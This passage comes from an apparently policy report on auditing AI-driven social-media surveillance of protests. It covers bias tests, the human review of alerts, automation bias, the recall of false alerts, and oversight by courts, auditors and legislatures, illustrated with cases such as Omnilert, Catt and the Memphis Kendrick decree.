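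One event can also involve both sides. ACLED counted more than 750 counter-demonstrations against Black Lives Matter protests in the year after George Floyd's murder. At such events, the auditor should attribute any violence to the side of the person who committed it.

Exact pairs are hard to write. The "abortion ban" and "gun ban" posts otherwise match word for word, but a keyword filter may react to "gun". Gun owners can't discuss their cause without that word, so the errors fall on one side even if, as the vendor could argue, they are ordinary keyword errors with no political origin. The auditor should keep such pairs and report them separately from pairs that don't mention a weapon.

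People will also disagree in good faith about which side a protest belongs to. An audit panel should include people from across politics and publish its rules for sorting protests before it sees any alerts. Where its members can't agree, the auditor can repeat the analysis with the disputed events reclassified. Suppose 40 of the 200 right-wing protests in a field audit were farmers' blockades or rallies against vaccine mandates, which some panel members would call neither left nor right. If the skew disappears when those 40 are counted as neither, the audit has found a problem with how the tool treats farmers and opponents of vaccine mandates, and the report should name those groups.

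## Reviewing alerts and correcting wrong ones

Even a tool with no partisan skew will raise mostly false alarms when violence is rare, so someone has to read each alert before an officer acts on it. A reviewer can do this in five steps:

1. Open the original post and the thread around it, and check the author, date and place. Do this before looking at the tool's score or summary.
2. Look for the conduct criteria: intent, target, means, time or place, and a reason to believe the threat. Copy out the words that support each one.
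3. Write a sentence or two on why the post does or doesn't meet the criteria, and sign it.
4. Choose a label: assembly with no threat information, unclear, or threat.
5. Send the alert only to people who need it for that label, and tell them when it expires and whom to ring if they have doubts.

Dataminr sent the US Marshals a fan's tweet about destroying the Met Gala. The tweet would have failed at the second step because it has a target but no sign that the fan meant to hurt anyone.

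The procedure needs an exception for emergencies. If a post names a victim and a time within the hour, the reviewer should phone a warning before filling in the form.

### How long the reading takes

The invented tool that examined 10,000 assemblies raised 585 alerts. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes 5,850 minutes, or 97.5 hours, and the reviewers spend 82.5 of those hours on false alarms. Over a year that is less than two hours a week. If the alerts all arrive in one week of national protests, and a reviewer can read carefully for 30 hours a week, the agency needs

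Reviewers = (alerts per week × minutes per alert) / (60 × reading hours per reviewer) = (585 × 10) / (60 × 30) = 3.25

An agency with one reviewer that week would have to leave more than two-thirds of the alerts unread or spend only about three minutes on each. Searching posts creates even more work, since the roughly 10,000 alerts in the million-post example would keep one reviewer busy for more than a year. The University of Houston administrator who received some 30 First Alert emails a day would have needed five hours a day to check them properly, on top of another job.

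Understaffed review teams tend to approve whatever the software suggests. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a person who must approve every decision "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput". *Power Echoes* (2026), a study of content moderation, cites earlier findings that moderators over-rely on algorithmic suggestions and that heavy workloads encourage mental shortcuts. Wrong flags can also wear reviewers out and distract them from real harm, a concern that *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) raises about moderators.

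Tired reviewers may also do the opposite and dismiss every alert. Someone who dismissed all 585 alerts unread would be right 85% of the time but miss all 90 violent events. A supervisor might not notice for months, because most days would pass without violence. The agency can catch both habits by slipping old alerts with known outcomes into the queue, some for harmless events and some for dangerous ones.

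Reading the highest-scoring alerts first saves some time. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that about half of hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of scores, so a moderator who started at the top would find hate roughly 16 times as fast as one who read at random. But precision was low among the top-scoring tweets, and the other half of the hateful tweets scored lower. Threats of violence are also much rarer than hate speech. An agency that can't afford enough reviewers should drop broad search terms such as "protest" before it cuts the time reviewers spend on each alert.

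### When people defer to software, and when they ignore it

No published experiment seems to have tested police analysts reviewing alerts about protests. The closest one used a military task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries. Each person decided whether a pictured plane was friendly or hostile, then usually received advice, some of it wrong, from what they were told was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

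On the easier pictures, where people could check the answer themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those figures understate the risk because they include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it and the public had an 18.2% chance. Military training may explain the difference, but the public also took the test three years earlier and was worse at identifying planes in practice rounds, though the estimates adjust for practice scores.

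Both groups failed to switch to correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is hard to interpret, since some people who kept their first answer may have been confident in it rather than suspicious of the AI. Ignoring good advice can be deadly, though. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after the crew rejected their combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian.

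Studies of professionals at work are more reassuring. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews research on judges who use software to assess defendants. The first randomised field trial, with a sample of 1,891, found no effect on the main outcomes, and the wider evidence doesn't suggest that judges use the software as a shortcut. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment in which child protection staff decided which reports of possible harm to investigate. Staff who had an algorithm's help made more equitable decisions than staff without it and, by the study's estimate, did better than the algorithm would have done alone. Their task is quite similar to reviewing alerts, because they screen a stream of reports and a wrong decision can lead to an innocent family being investigated.

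The results differ partly because judges are used to giving reasons for their decisions, while an analyst with 80 unread alerts may only have to click a button. So an agency shouldn't assume its reviewers will behave like judges unless it gives them comparable time and responsibility.

It would probably help if alert reviewers chose a provisional label before the software showed its score. People in the aircraft experiment likewise had to commit to an answer before they received any advice, and the researchers reminded them of that answer. Reviewers would probably also benefit from knowing how well the tool has performed. Cadets took advice nearly twice as often from an adviser described as extensively tested as from one described as still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%), while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

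The software could also present the case against its own alert. *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025) tested supportive, neutral and argumentative feedback on notes people had written about online posts, and credits the improvement to engaging with opposing arguments. A threat-assessment tool could show the most innocent plausible reading of a post beside the most alarming one. For "we're going to shut this city down on Saturday", the innocent reading would be that the writer expects a large march.

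Reviewers will still need these precautions with a better tool, because few people will read an alert carefully after a hundred correct ones in a row. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more over-reliance errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied.

### A cancelled alert that still brought armed police

Even good reviewers can't prevent harm if their decision doesn't reach everyone who saw the alert. On 20 October 2025, Omnilert, an AI system that searches school camera images for guns, flagged a student who had been eating crisps outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The case didn't involve a protest, but it shows how people can keep acting on an alert after it has been withdrawn.

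Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04pm | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06pm | School safety staff and a police colleague review it and cancel it |
| 7:17pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

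Police drew their guns on the student 17 minutes after the reviewers had cancelled the alert. The software made the original error. The company's human reviewers missed it too, according to *Omnilert* by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. This claim about the company's reviewers is an allegation, because the committee represents four students who sued the company, the county and others in November 2026. People and procedures were responsible for what happened after the cancellation.

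Maryland's inspector general for education investigated the alert, and The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reported the findings. Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, paused the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make someone overlook the later text cancelling the alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, replacing the texts with an app that shows everyone the same thing, and training staff twice a year.

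Baltimore County Public Schools had sent the principal the alert only "for awareness purposes", because the safety office was responsible for deciding whether to involve the police. But anyone who receives a picture of an apparent gunman may reasonably call for help. The lawsuit alleges that the principal passed on a screenshot and that the school's officer forwarded it to the police. A screenshot still shows an alert as live after the system cancels it. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law recommends that dispatch systems log cancellations automatically and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending officers.

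Agencies can send alerts about marches as links to a live record instead of as a picture or a block of text. The record should show "withdrawn" across the top as soon as a reviewer withdraws the alert. Some people will still copy the contents, so each alert also needs an expiry time and a phone number for recipients to call before they act on it.

### After the label has gone out

When an agency discovers that it has flagged a lawful event as a threat, it should first recall the alert from every recipient. The recall should use the same channel, identify the original alert, and tell people plainly to stop acting on it. Each recipient should confirm that they have read the recall and name anyone they forwarded the alert to. The agency should also phone any officer who may already be on the way. These steps should be quick, because even Minot's correction, sent after 52 minutes, came too late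 to stop the screenshots.

The agency should then tell the organisers what it sent, to whom, and what it has withdrawn. Police may object that this reveals their methods, but that objection is weak if they have found no threat and have nothing left to investigate. They may also object that it frightens people who would never have known. This objection has some force, since writing to the organisers of all 495 falsely flagged assemblies would alarm many people over emails that nobody acted on. A sensible rule is to notify organisers if the false label left the reviewing office or changed what anyone did. If a reviewer dismissed the alert at once, deleting it is enough.

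To correct the records, the agency needs to search for copies in case files, other agencies' systems and the vendor's database. Many of those copies may fall outside 28 CFR Part 23, so the agency shouldn't rely on that rule to correct them. If a person has been falsely labeled, the agency should delete the entry rather than add "no threat found", because the name will still turn up in searches if the entry remains.

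Deletion can also destroy evidence that a wrongly flagged person needs for a complaint. The agency should offer them a copy before deleting records and respect any legal duty to preserve them. It should keep an account of the error that omits the marchers' names but includes the search terms, settings, reviewer's reason and date of the recall, so that outside auditors can check it.

Next, someone has to find out whether the software, an analyst or a policy caused the error, and look for other alerts with the same cause. If a keyword matched a band's name, it has probably matched other fans' posts. If the agency can't find the cause, it should say so.

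The agency should publish the correction wherever people saw the original claim. It should describe the event accurately, admit that calling it a threat was wrong, and explain what caused the error. If the false alert was never shared outside the police, the agency should ask the organisers before naming them, since a public correction could spread the accusation to thousands of people who had never heard it.

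### Why accurate records may still have to go

John Catt, a British peace campaigner born in 1925, had been going to demonstrations since 1948. From 2005 he joined protests against a factory in Brighton that made weapons components. Some of these protests involved serious disorder. Police arrested him twice for obstructing the highway, but no court ever convicted him of any offence.

*Catt v. the United Kingdom* (2019), a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, describes how John Catt asked the police in 2010 what they held on him and received 66 entries from what they called the "Extremism database". Most gave his name, address, date of birth and presence at protests outside a factory, but 13 concerned other events, including a trade union conference and a demonstration about Gaza. He asked the police to delete the entries, and they refused without giving reasons.

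The UK Supreme Court sided with the police in 2015 by four votes to one. Lord Sumption, for the majority, called the invasion of privacy minor, because Catt had marched in public to draw attention to a cause. He also argued that police can judge the value of most intelligence only in hindsight, and that appearing in someone else's record didn't mark Catt as an extremist. Lord Toulson dissented, saying he couldn't see what value the police had identified in indefinitely keeping such records about a man they had concluded was not known to be violent.

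The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that the United Kingdom had violated Catt's right to private life. It accepted that the police had good reason to collect the information, since he had repeatedly and publicly aligned himself with a violent protest group, but it objected to their keeping it. The rules set a minimum of six years before a review but no maximum, and it was unclear whether anyone had carried out meaningful reviews. Information about political opinions deserves special protection, and the judges inferred, without measuring it, that keeping the information must have had a "chilling effect".

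Officers were applying a flawed policy, and nothing in the judgment suggests that software selected Catt. The entries may all have been accurate, and correcting them would have achieved nothing, because the harm came from keeping a peaceful man's politics in an extremism database. The ruling doesn't bind American agencies, but they can have the same problem whenever they store an accurate note about a lawful march in a threat database.

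The police had trouble finding their records on Catt as well as justifying them. After a wider clean-up, they believed that only two reports still mentioned him, and the Supreme Court decided the case on that basis. The government later discovered four more, and the police could not explain why they had not disclosed them earlier. The original 66 entries came from files on other people and reports that mentioned Catt in passing, so deleting a file under his name would have removed none of them.

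The government also argued that finding and deleting every entry would be too much work because the database was not fully automated. The judges replied that a state can't build a database that is hard to edit and then use that as a reason to keep information in it. Entries in the Pentagon's TALON database were also hard to delete. A buyer can check for this problem before signing a contract by asking the vendor to add a fictional protester to several other people's files, then find and delete every mention.

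## Oversight by auditors, courts and legislatures

John Catt learned what information the police held on him because he asked for it, and he then spent nine years going through four courts to win a final ruling. Most people never learn that a tool has flagged them, so their cases come to light only if an outsider has the right to investigate. Outsiders differ widely in what they can see and what they can make an agency do.

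| Overseer | What it can see | What it can order |
|---|---|---|
| Court enforcing a decree (Memphis) | Police records, search terms, sworn testimony | Training, new rules and regular reports, on pain of contempt |
| City auditor (Portland) | City records and staff | Nothing; it recommends changes in public |
| Police inspector general (New York) | Confidential investigation files | Nothing; the department must reply in writing |
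| Court hearing a new lawsuit | The parties' claims, and later the evidence they have to exchange | An end to the surveillance, and sometimes deletion of records |
| City council with a surveillance ordinance | The proposed use policy and annual reports | Refusal of the purchase |
| Social media platform | Part of what a developer does with its data | Loss of access |

### Memphis and the list of search terms

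In 1976 the mayor of Memphis ordered the police to burn their intelligence files on activists as the ACLU prepared to sue over them. The city settled two years later by agreeing to the Kendrick consent decree, which a federal court can enforce. Its central promise is not to gather "political intelligence". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Blanchard v. City of Memphis* explains that the term covers any investigation into the lawful exercise of First Amendment rights, even by an officer with no partisan motive.

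In February 2017 several activists sued the city over a list of people who needed a police escort inside City Hall. They alleged that the list named all of them, according to the US District Court for the Western District of Tennessee's *Opinion and Order*. The ACLU of Tennessee joined the case and later became the only plaintiff. Judge Jon McCalla ruled before the trial that the city had broken the decree in several ways. The ACLU of Tennessee's *Plaintiffs Post Trial Brief on the Merits* mentions the escort list, the "Joint Intelligence Briefings" that police circulated, and the plainclothes officers who photographed and identified protesters. After the trial, the ACLU of Tennessee (2018) said that officers had also covertly watched church services, a festival of Black-owned food trucks, and a tree planting in memory of a teenager whom Memphis police had killed.

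In his main ruling, in October 2018, Judge McCalla of the US District Court for the Western District of Tennessee traced six violations to the city's failure to teach officers what the decree required. He did not sanction anyone for viewpoint discrimination, and he found that officers had mostly respected protesters' rights regardless of the protesters' views. People made these errors, mainly because of poor training. Software helped them collect posts, but nothing in the ruling suggests that it malfunctioned.

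The Memphis rule is stricter than most. An earlier ruling, the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part the ACLU-TN's Motion*, established that "political intelligence" does not depend on whether the people being investigated obeyed city ordinances, so police can't avoid the decree by pointing to a missing permit. According to the ACLU, McCalla also held that police gather political intelligence when they learn about lawful events by monitoring social media. A Memphis officer would therefore probably violate the decree just by subscribing to a feed called "demonstrations". By contrast, the law in Washington, D.C., lets police gather public information about future assemblies without approval.

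The decree is so strict that an officer who needs to close a road may have to learn about a march from its organisers or its permit application. That is manageable for planned events, and the decree allows criminal investigations that happen to involve protected activity if a senior officer authorises them in writing.

The court's remedies included new training, an approval process for such investigations, written guidelines for social media searches, and an independent monitor. The court also required the city to submit every search term that officers used on social media, every three months according to the Clearinghouse. This was the most useful remedy against misclassification, because an outsider who sees "protest" or an activist's name on the list can ask why officers searched for it, and can run the swap test on the terms without seeing anyone's posts.

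The city did not comply. In a later order, the US District Court for the Western District of Tennessee found that the duty to report search terms covered all on-duty officers collecting information on social media, not just one unit or searches made with "collators", programs that gather posts from many accounts. A department that reports only its intelligence unit's searches would omit, for example, a detective's search for a march on a phone. Collecting terms from every officer is a lot of work, though software that logs searches automatically would do most of it.

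A search-term list drawn up in 2018 would also miss much of what a current tool does. An officer can tick a vendor's "civil unrest" topic without typing a search term, or ask a language model for "posts suggesting trouble on Saturday", a request no one can judge without seeing the model's other instructions. An updated duty would cover topics, prompts, filters and the accounts an agency follows.

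The city had asked McCalla to end the decree, arguing that technology had made it obsolete. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reported that the judge viewed the request unfavorably because the decree's central ideas did not depend on the technology of 1978. The two sides later negotiated changes, and the court's *Modified Decree* cites the spread of social media as one reason for them. This is a sensible compromise, because a rule written for paper files needed updating, but the city had just violated the decree and was poorly placed to judge whether it was still necessary.

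The monitor, former US attorney Edward Stanton, could inspect the department's work and report on it, but only the judge could enforce the decree. According to the Monitoring Team's *Second Quarterly (Q2) Report* (2019), the court ordered the team to set goals for the next 90 days and then report on progress towards them. The Memphis Police Department's *Kendrick Consent Decree* page contains the monitor's reports and the main court orders, including the one on the missing search terms, which makes Memphis unusually easy for outsiders to check.

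The arrangement became less independent when McCalla decided to replace the monitor with two attorneys on the city's payroll. Critics told the Institute for Public Service Reporting, in *Judge Weakens Protections Against Police Spying, Critics Charge*, that the change would weaken the decree. Cities generally pay independent monitors too, so the money matters less than whether the city can dismiss the person who criticises it. The plaintiff, the ACLU of Tennessee, still uses the decree. When President Trump sent federal agencies and the National Guard to Memphis in September 2025, it reminded the city of its duties in *Critical Compliance Requirements Under the Modified Kendrick Consent Decree* (2025). On 1 April 2026 it demanded an investigation of police conduct at the "No Kings" march four days earlier, in its *Formal Demand for Investigation into Violations of the Modified Kendrick Consent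 Decree* (2026). The demand does not establish that the police broke the rules again, but few cities have anyone with the right to make one.

### Portland and New York

Portland's city auditor reviewed police intelligence-gathering after the long protests of 2020 and published the results in April 2022 as *Police Intelligence-Gathering and Surveillance: Better management needed to protect civil rights*. For decades, Oregon law has forbidden police to collect or keep information about people's political, religious or social views unless it directly relates to a criminal investigation and there are reasonable grounds to suspect them of a crime. The auditor found that officers needed clearer direction on what they could collect about protests, and that the bureau needed better rules for surveillance technology. The state law does little to protect protesters if officers are not told how to apply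 it.

In an August 2016 report, New York's inspector general for the police examined whether police investigations of political activity followed the Handschu guidelines. The office had access to the confidential files of the police department's Intelligence Bureau, which ordinary auditors rarely see. In every file it sampled, the police had an adequate factual basis for opening the investigation, but more than half the time they continued investigating after their authorisation had expired. Applications to use informants or undercover officers were supposed to explain the person's role in that particular case, but officers pasted in standard text. The same typing error appeared in virtually every application, going back more than a decade.

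The police regarded the missed deadlines as largely a paperwork problem, and an investigation can still be well founded after a form expires. The repeated typing error is harder to excuse, because it suggests that neither the officers applying nor the commanders approving were reading the applications. A threat-assessment tool makes this kind of failure easier, since software can write a fluent and slightly different justification for every request.

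More than 95% of the files involved Muslims or political activity associated with Islam. That figure is alarming, but it can't establish bias by the police on its own, because the inspector general did not compare these cases with the conduct of people the police had chosen not to investigate. An audit designed to detect bias has to include those people too.

The inspector general could not order the department to change anything, but Judge Haight drew on the report that October when he rejected the first version of the revised Handschu settlement. Advisory reports seem to work best when someone with more power reads them, such as a judge or a council that controls the budget.

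### Why it is hard to sue over surveillance

People who challenge surveillance in US courts usually have to overcome *Laird v. Tatum*, which the Supreme Court decided 5–4 in 1972. After soldiers helped suppress riots in the 1960s, the Army built up files on civilian political activity, taking much of the information from newspapers and public meetings. Activists sued, arguing that the files discouraged people from speaking.

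The Court dismissed the case without deciding whether the programme was lawful. A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, meaning a real injury that the defendant caused and that a judge could remedy. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that a "subjective" chill was not enough. The plaintiffs had to show a specific present harm or a specific threat of future harm, and the existence of a system for gathering information did not alone meet that requirement. Burger distinguished this case from earlier ones in which the government had regulated people, forbidden something or compelled them to act.

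The standing rule is meant to stop judges from supervising every government programme that somebody dislikes, but it is hard for protesters to meet. Burger remarked that the plaintiffs did not seem to have been frightened into silence. People willing to sue the Army seldom are, and those who do stay at home may not want to put their names on a lawsuit. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Court held that people can't create standing by spending money to avoid surveillance that they merely fear.

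Most of the people affected by the alerts described earlier would fail this test. The organiser of the march at Lake & Lyndale could show that Dataminr had told the police about it, but not that anything happened to the marchers as a result. An airman at Minot would have had a better argument because the message contained an explicit warning about his career, though the correction 52 minutes later would have weakened that argument.

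State courts can be more open to these lawsuits. In *White v. Davis* (1975), the California Supreme Court let a case go ahead against the Los Angeles police, whose officers had posed as students at the University of California, Los Angeles, and compiled dossiers on professors and students. According to the ACLU of Northern California's *This Ruling Protects Your Privacy on Social Media*, the judges saw a "substantial probability" that covert police surveillance would chill speech. The plaintiff, the historian Hayden White, sued as a taxpayer objecting to unlawful spending, so he did not have to prove that the surveillance had silenced him.

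A person can also sue for records without showing any injury beyond the agency's failure to hand them over. In May 2018 the ACLU asked seven federal agencies for documents about their social media surveillance, and it sued in January 2019 after receiving none. Justia's *ACLU Allowed to Move Forward in Lawsuit Seeking FBI Documents* describes a judge's ruling that November, 18 months after the request, that let the case continue. Records suits have uncovered many of the known cases of misclassification, but they take too long to help anyone planning a march.

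### The unions' lawsuit

Three large unions tested the limits of *Laird* in October 2025 by suing the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). They represent car workers, communications workers and teachers, and many of their members are not US citizens. EFF (2026), a digital-rights group that helps represent the unions in the case, published the latest version of the complaint. The unions allege that the two departments run a joint programme that searches the online speech of visa holders and permanent residents for views the administration dislikes, then punishes those who express them through the immigration system. They also allege that officials publicise the programme to frighten people into silence.

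The claimed injury is mostly that people have stopped doing certain things. Members say they have deleted accounts, avoided criticising the administration and stayed away from rallies. One declined to report a wage-theft claim, according to EFF. The unions say they are harmed too, because they can't organise or represent workers who are afraid to be seen with them.

The teachers' union supported this with a survey, which the government's lawyers summarise in *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (Clayton and Jude, 2026). Of 1,008 respondents who already knew of the alleged programme, 332 said they had changed their social media activity because of it. Of the 54 noncitizens who answered, 43 had done so. In the communications workers' survey, 12 members said they had cut back or changed their union activity, for example by attending fewer rallies or hiding their identity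 at them.

These figures are more relevant to assemblies than Penney's study of Wikipedia readers, but they can't show how common the effect is. The teachers' survey drew 1,655 responses from a union with 1.8 million members, and frightened people had more reason to answer. Still, it shows that some people who knew about the surveillance say they changed their behaviour because of it, and that noncitizens reported this far more often than other respondents.

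Clayton and Jude, answering for the government, denied that the unions had described a single programme. They said the unions had combined separate statements by agencies with different jobs, and that a State Department cable of March 2025 allowed officials to revoke a visa only on "particularized information" that the holder was ineligible. They added that US Citizenship and Immigration Services, the DHS agency that handles applications such as naturalisation, had completed 12,502 individual social media checks in the 2025 fiscal year. That is far fewer than the millions of people the unions mention, although a count of individual checks might not include automated scans.

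In the second part of their argument, the lawyers relied on *Laird* and said the members had only a subjective fear, since the surveys did not record what each person had wanted to say or why they thought the government would punish it. They also said that most vetting applies to people seeking a visa or another benefit, and that the unions had not shown that any member was about to apply for one. Finally, they argued that Congress had reserved challenges to deportation for the immigration courts and the appeals courts above them, and had limited other judges' power to block parts of immigration law.

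The unions replied that their members faced more than a vague chill. Their opposition brief, published by EFF, listed four injuries: viewpoint discrimination, coercive threats, demands to disclose social media accounts and make them public, and the loss of speech that members had a right to hear. This puts the case nearer to those Burger distinguished from *Laird*, because the government can cancel a visa, while the Army could do nothing comparable to the people in its files. In May 2026, according to Law360, the unions also told the judge that a new Supreme Court ruling supported their standing. The ruling, which makes it easier for groups on either political side to challenge a government's scrutiny of its critics, came in a case brought by First Choice Women's Resource Centers, an anti-abortion group that had objected to a New Jersey subpoena for its donors' names.

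On 1 October 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the case. He held that the court had jurisdiction and that the unions had standing to sue on behalf of their members and themselves, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*. Femia (2026), in *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration's Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward*, calls the decision the unions' first major ruling in the case.

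The ruling came at a stage when a judge generally accepts a plaintiff's plausible allegations as true, so Hellerstein has not found that the programme exists in the form the unions describe or that it breaks the law. The unions want the government to stop the surveillance and purge the records, but by mid-November the court had neither ordered a remedy nor decided how far one could go. If the unions prove their case, the fault will lie with policy, because any software would have been finding the opinions that officials had set it to find.

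The decision may not help other protesters much. Another federal judge could disagree with it, and a citizen whose march appears in a police alert can't claim to be at risk of losing a visa. It may be more useful in the next stage of the case, when the unions can ask the government for documents about which tools it used and what it set them to search for.

### Rules set in advance

Lawsuits come after the harm, so legislatures and executives have also tried to set conditions that agencies must meet before using a tool. The main federal rule in the United States is a memo that the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, issued in April 2025. It requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, keep a human involved and offer people a way to appeal. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for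 decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, though an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers.

The memo lists social media monitoring by law enforcement among the uses presumed to be high-impact, but the agency itself decides whether the presumption holds, which weakens the safeguard. It can argue that the tool is not a "principal basis" for anything because an alert is only a lead and an officer makes the real decision. That argument is plausible for a traffic notice about a march, but much less so for a score used to choose which visa files an official opens, even if the official has the final say. The memo also exempts national security systems and doesn't apply to city police or universities. An auditor of a federal agency should therefore start with its public inventory of AI uses, and ask how the agency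 classified each monitoring tool and who signed the decision.

About two dozen American cities and counties, including Seattle, Oakland and San Francisco, have surveillance ordinances. Typically, the police must publish a policy on how they will use a new technology, hold a public hearing and get the council's approval before buying it, then report on it each year. New York City's version, the POST Act of 2020, requires publication but not approval. The New York police had opposed it, arguing that it would give criminals and terrorists a road map. That objection has some force for the technical details of a wiretap, but little for a rule such as "we do not search for the word 'protest'", which would work just as well if published.

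An ordinance helps only if its definition of surveillance technology covers both software that scans public posts and alert services bought as "news". Voters and councils can also relax these laws. In March 2024, San Francisco's voters let police try out new surveillance technology for up to a year before getting approval. Supporters argued that the approval process had left police with outdated tools. That is a fair complaint about drones and cameras, but a year is long enough for police to use a monitoring tool throughout an entire election campaign.

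Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI that predicts, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. As in the American rules, the word "solely" leaves a loophole, because a vendor can add one arrest record to the profile and fall outside the ban. The Act classifies other systems that assess a person's risk of offending as high-risk when police use them, along with systems that profile people during criminal investigations. These systems must keep logs, meet accuracy standards and allow human oversight, and police must assess their effect on fundamental rights before using them.

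The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The law-enforcement provisions mainly concern individuals, so a threat score for an organiser would probably be high-risk, but an alert that wrongly labels a march as dangerous without profiling anyone might not be. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

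Social media companies can act faster than legislatures because they control the data. Facebook and Instagram cut off Geofeedia's access in September 2016, after the ACLU of Northern California told them what it had found about the firm's work for police. Twitter did the same in October, after the ACLU published records about that work. In March 2017, Facebook and Instagram explicitly banned the use of their data for surveillance tools. In 2018, Facebook disabled a "Bob Smith" account that Memphis police had used to befriend activists, along with several other fake accounts, and told the police to stop creating them. Facebook's parent company, Meta, sued Voyager Labs in January 2023, alleging that the firm had used more than 38,000 fake accounts to copy people's profiles.

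In these cases, platforms enforced their terms after outside pressure or a direct violation of their own rules. Twitter was stricter with Geofeedia than with Dataminr, in which it had invested. Platforms can also change their terms at any time, and protesters have no right to enforce them. These terms are a poor substitute for a law, though a buyer can usefully write them into a contract as an extra safeguard.

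### A ban, or regulated use with audits

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to ban population-wide sentiment analysis, which it distinguishes from following a suspect's public posts. An agency that wanted to know who disliked it used to need many people to read many posts. That expense protected the public better than most laws did, but AI has removed it. The group adds that Freedom House, which rates countries' freedoms, lowered the US score for internet freedom in 2025 partly because of federal plans for AI surveillance.

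Libertarians share much of this worry. Bondank (2026), in *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance*, a commentary republished by the Cato Institute, argues that a product sold for reading number plates has become one that can track dissenters. Conservatives in Congress have been less consistent about the remedy. The Republicans who objected to the Postal Service's monitoring in 2021 thought the work might belong with professional intelligence agencies, which would have let it continue elsewhere. That may not reassure people who remember the FBI's Richmond memo about Catholics.

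Police organisations generally prefer regulation to a ban. In its 2014 technology policy framework, the International Association of Chiefs of Police asked departments to specify the purpose of each tool, limit the data it collects, evaluate how well it works and audit its use. The argument against a ban is that one written for current software will either miss later software or forbid something valuable. Inspectors who examined the 2024 British riots wanted police to find online incitement faster, which a loosely worded ban on analysing public posts could prevent. A police chief might also want to measure sentiment for a harmless reason, such as learning whether residents trust the police more after a reform, though a survey would be a better way to find out.

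Audited rules have a discouraging record, however. Memphis police failed to report their search terms as a court order required, New York detectives let their authorisations lapse, and the Pentagon kept TALON reports beyond its own 90-day limit. Such violations may go unnoticed at agencies without auditors. In these cases somebody did notice, but only after the surveillance had taken place.

The two proposals are compatible because they suit different tools. Measuring the mood of whole populations does not help establish whether anyone meets the conduct criteria for a threat, since anger at an agency is not evidence of a target or a plan. Agencies would therefore lose very little if Congress banned sentiment analysis, provided that the ban defined it by what a tool does with posts rather than by what the vendor calls it. Searches for specific threats of violence and notices of road closures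 are useful, so they need limits and audits instead of a ban. Banning sentiment analysis alone would address very few of the documented misclassifications, because most of them came from event alerts, keyword searches and people writing bulletins.

### A minimum audit file

An audit is only as good as the records that the agency has kept, as the postal auditors discovered. An agency should keep one file for each tool, with at least these seven parts:

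| Part | What the agency records | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The decision that each search was meant to inform, who approved it and when it ends | Did the search continue after the decision or the deadline had passed? |
| Criteria | The written definition of a threat, with every earlier version | Does each rule pass the swap test? |
| Search terms | Keywords, topics, prompts, filters, places and followed accounts, with the dates of changes | Does any term describe a cause or a lawful assembly? |
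| Alert log | Time, source, label, reviewer's reason, recipients and any action taken | Do the reasons fit the particular posts, or has someone pasted them in? |
| Error rates by side | False alarms and misses for left, right and neither, with sample sizes and margins of error | Was the sample large enough to detect a gap? |
| Corrections | Each wrong label, its cause (software, analyst, policy or unknown), and the recall | Did every recipient confirm the recall? |
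| Vendor access terms | The contract, the platform's rules and the agency's right to test the tool and obtain its logs | Do the alerts received comply with the terms? |

The agency should address the last part before it signs a contract. A vendor that treats its filters as a trade secret can make the third and fifth parts impossible to complete, so the contract should let auditors see the settings in confidence and run their own paired tests. It should also require the vendor to announce any change of model, because an error rate measured on the old model may not apply to the new one.

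An audit file could itself become a list of protesters. To prevent this, the agency should delete names and posts when an alert expires and keep only the log entry. The auditor still needs some complete alerts to check whether the reviewers were right, so a program should set aside a random sample, perhaps 200 a quarter. Only the auditor should be able to open these alerts, and the auditor should destroy them after the review. The agency should publish everything else once a year, except details that would expose a current investigation or a named person.
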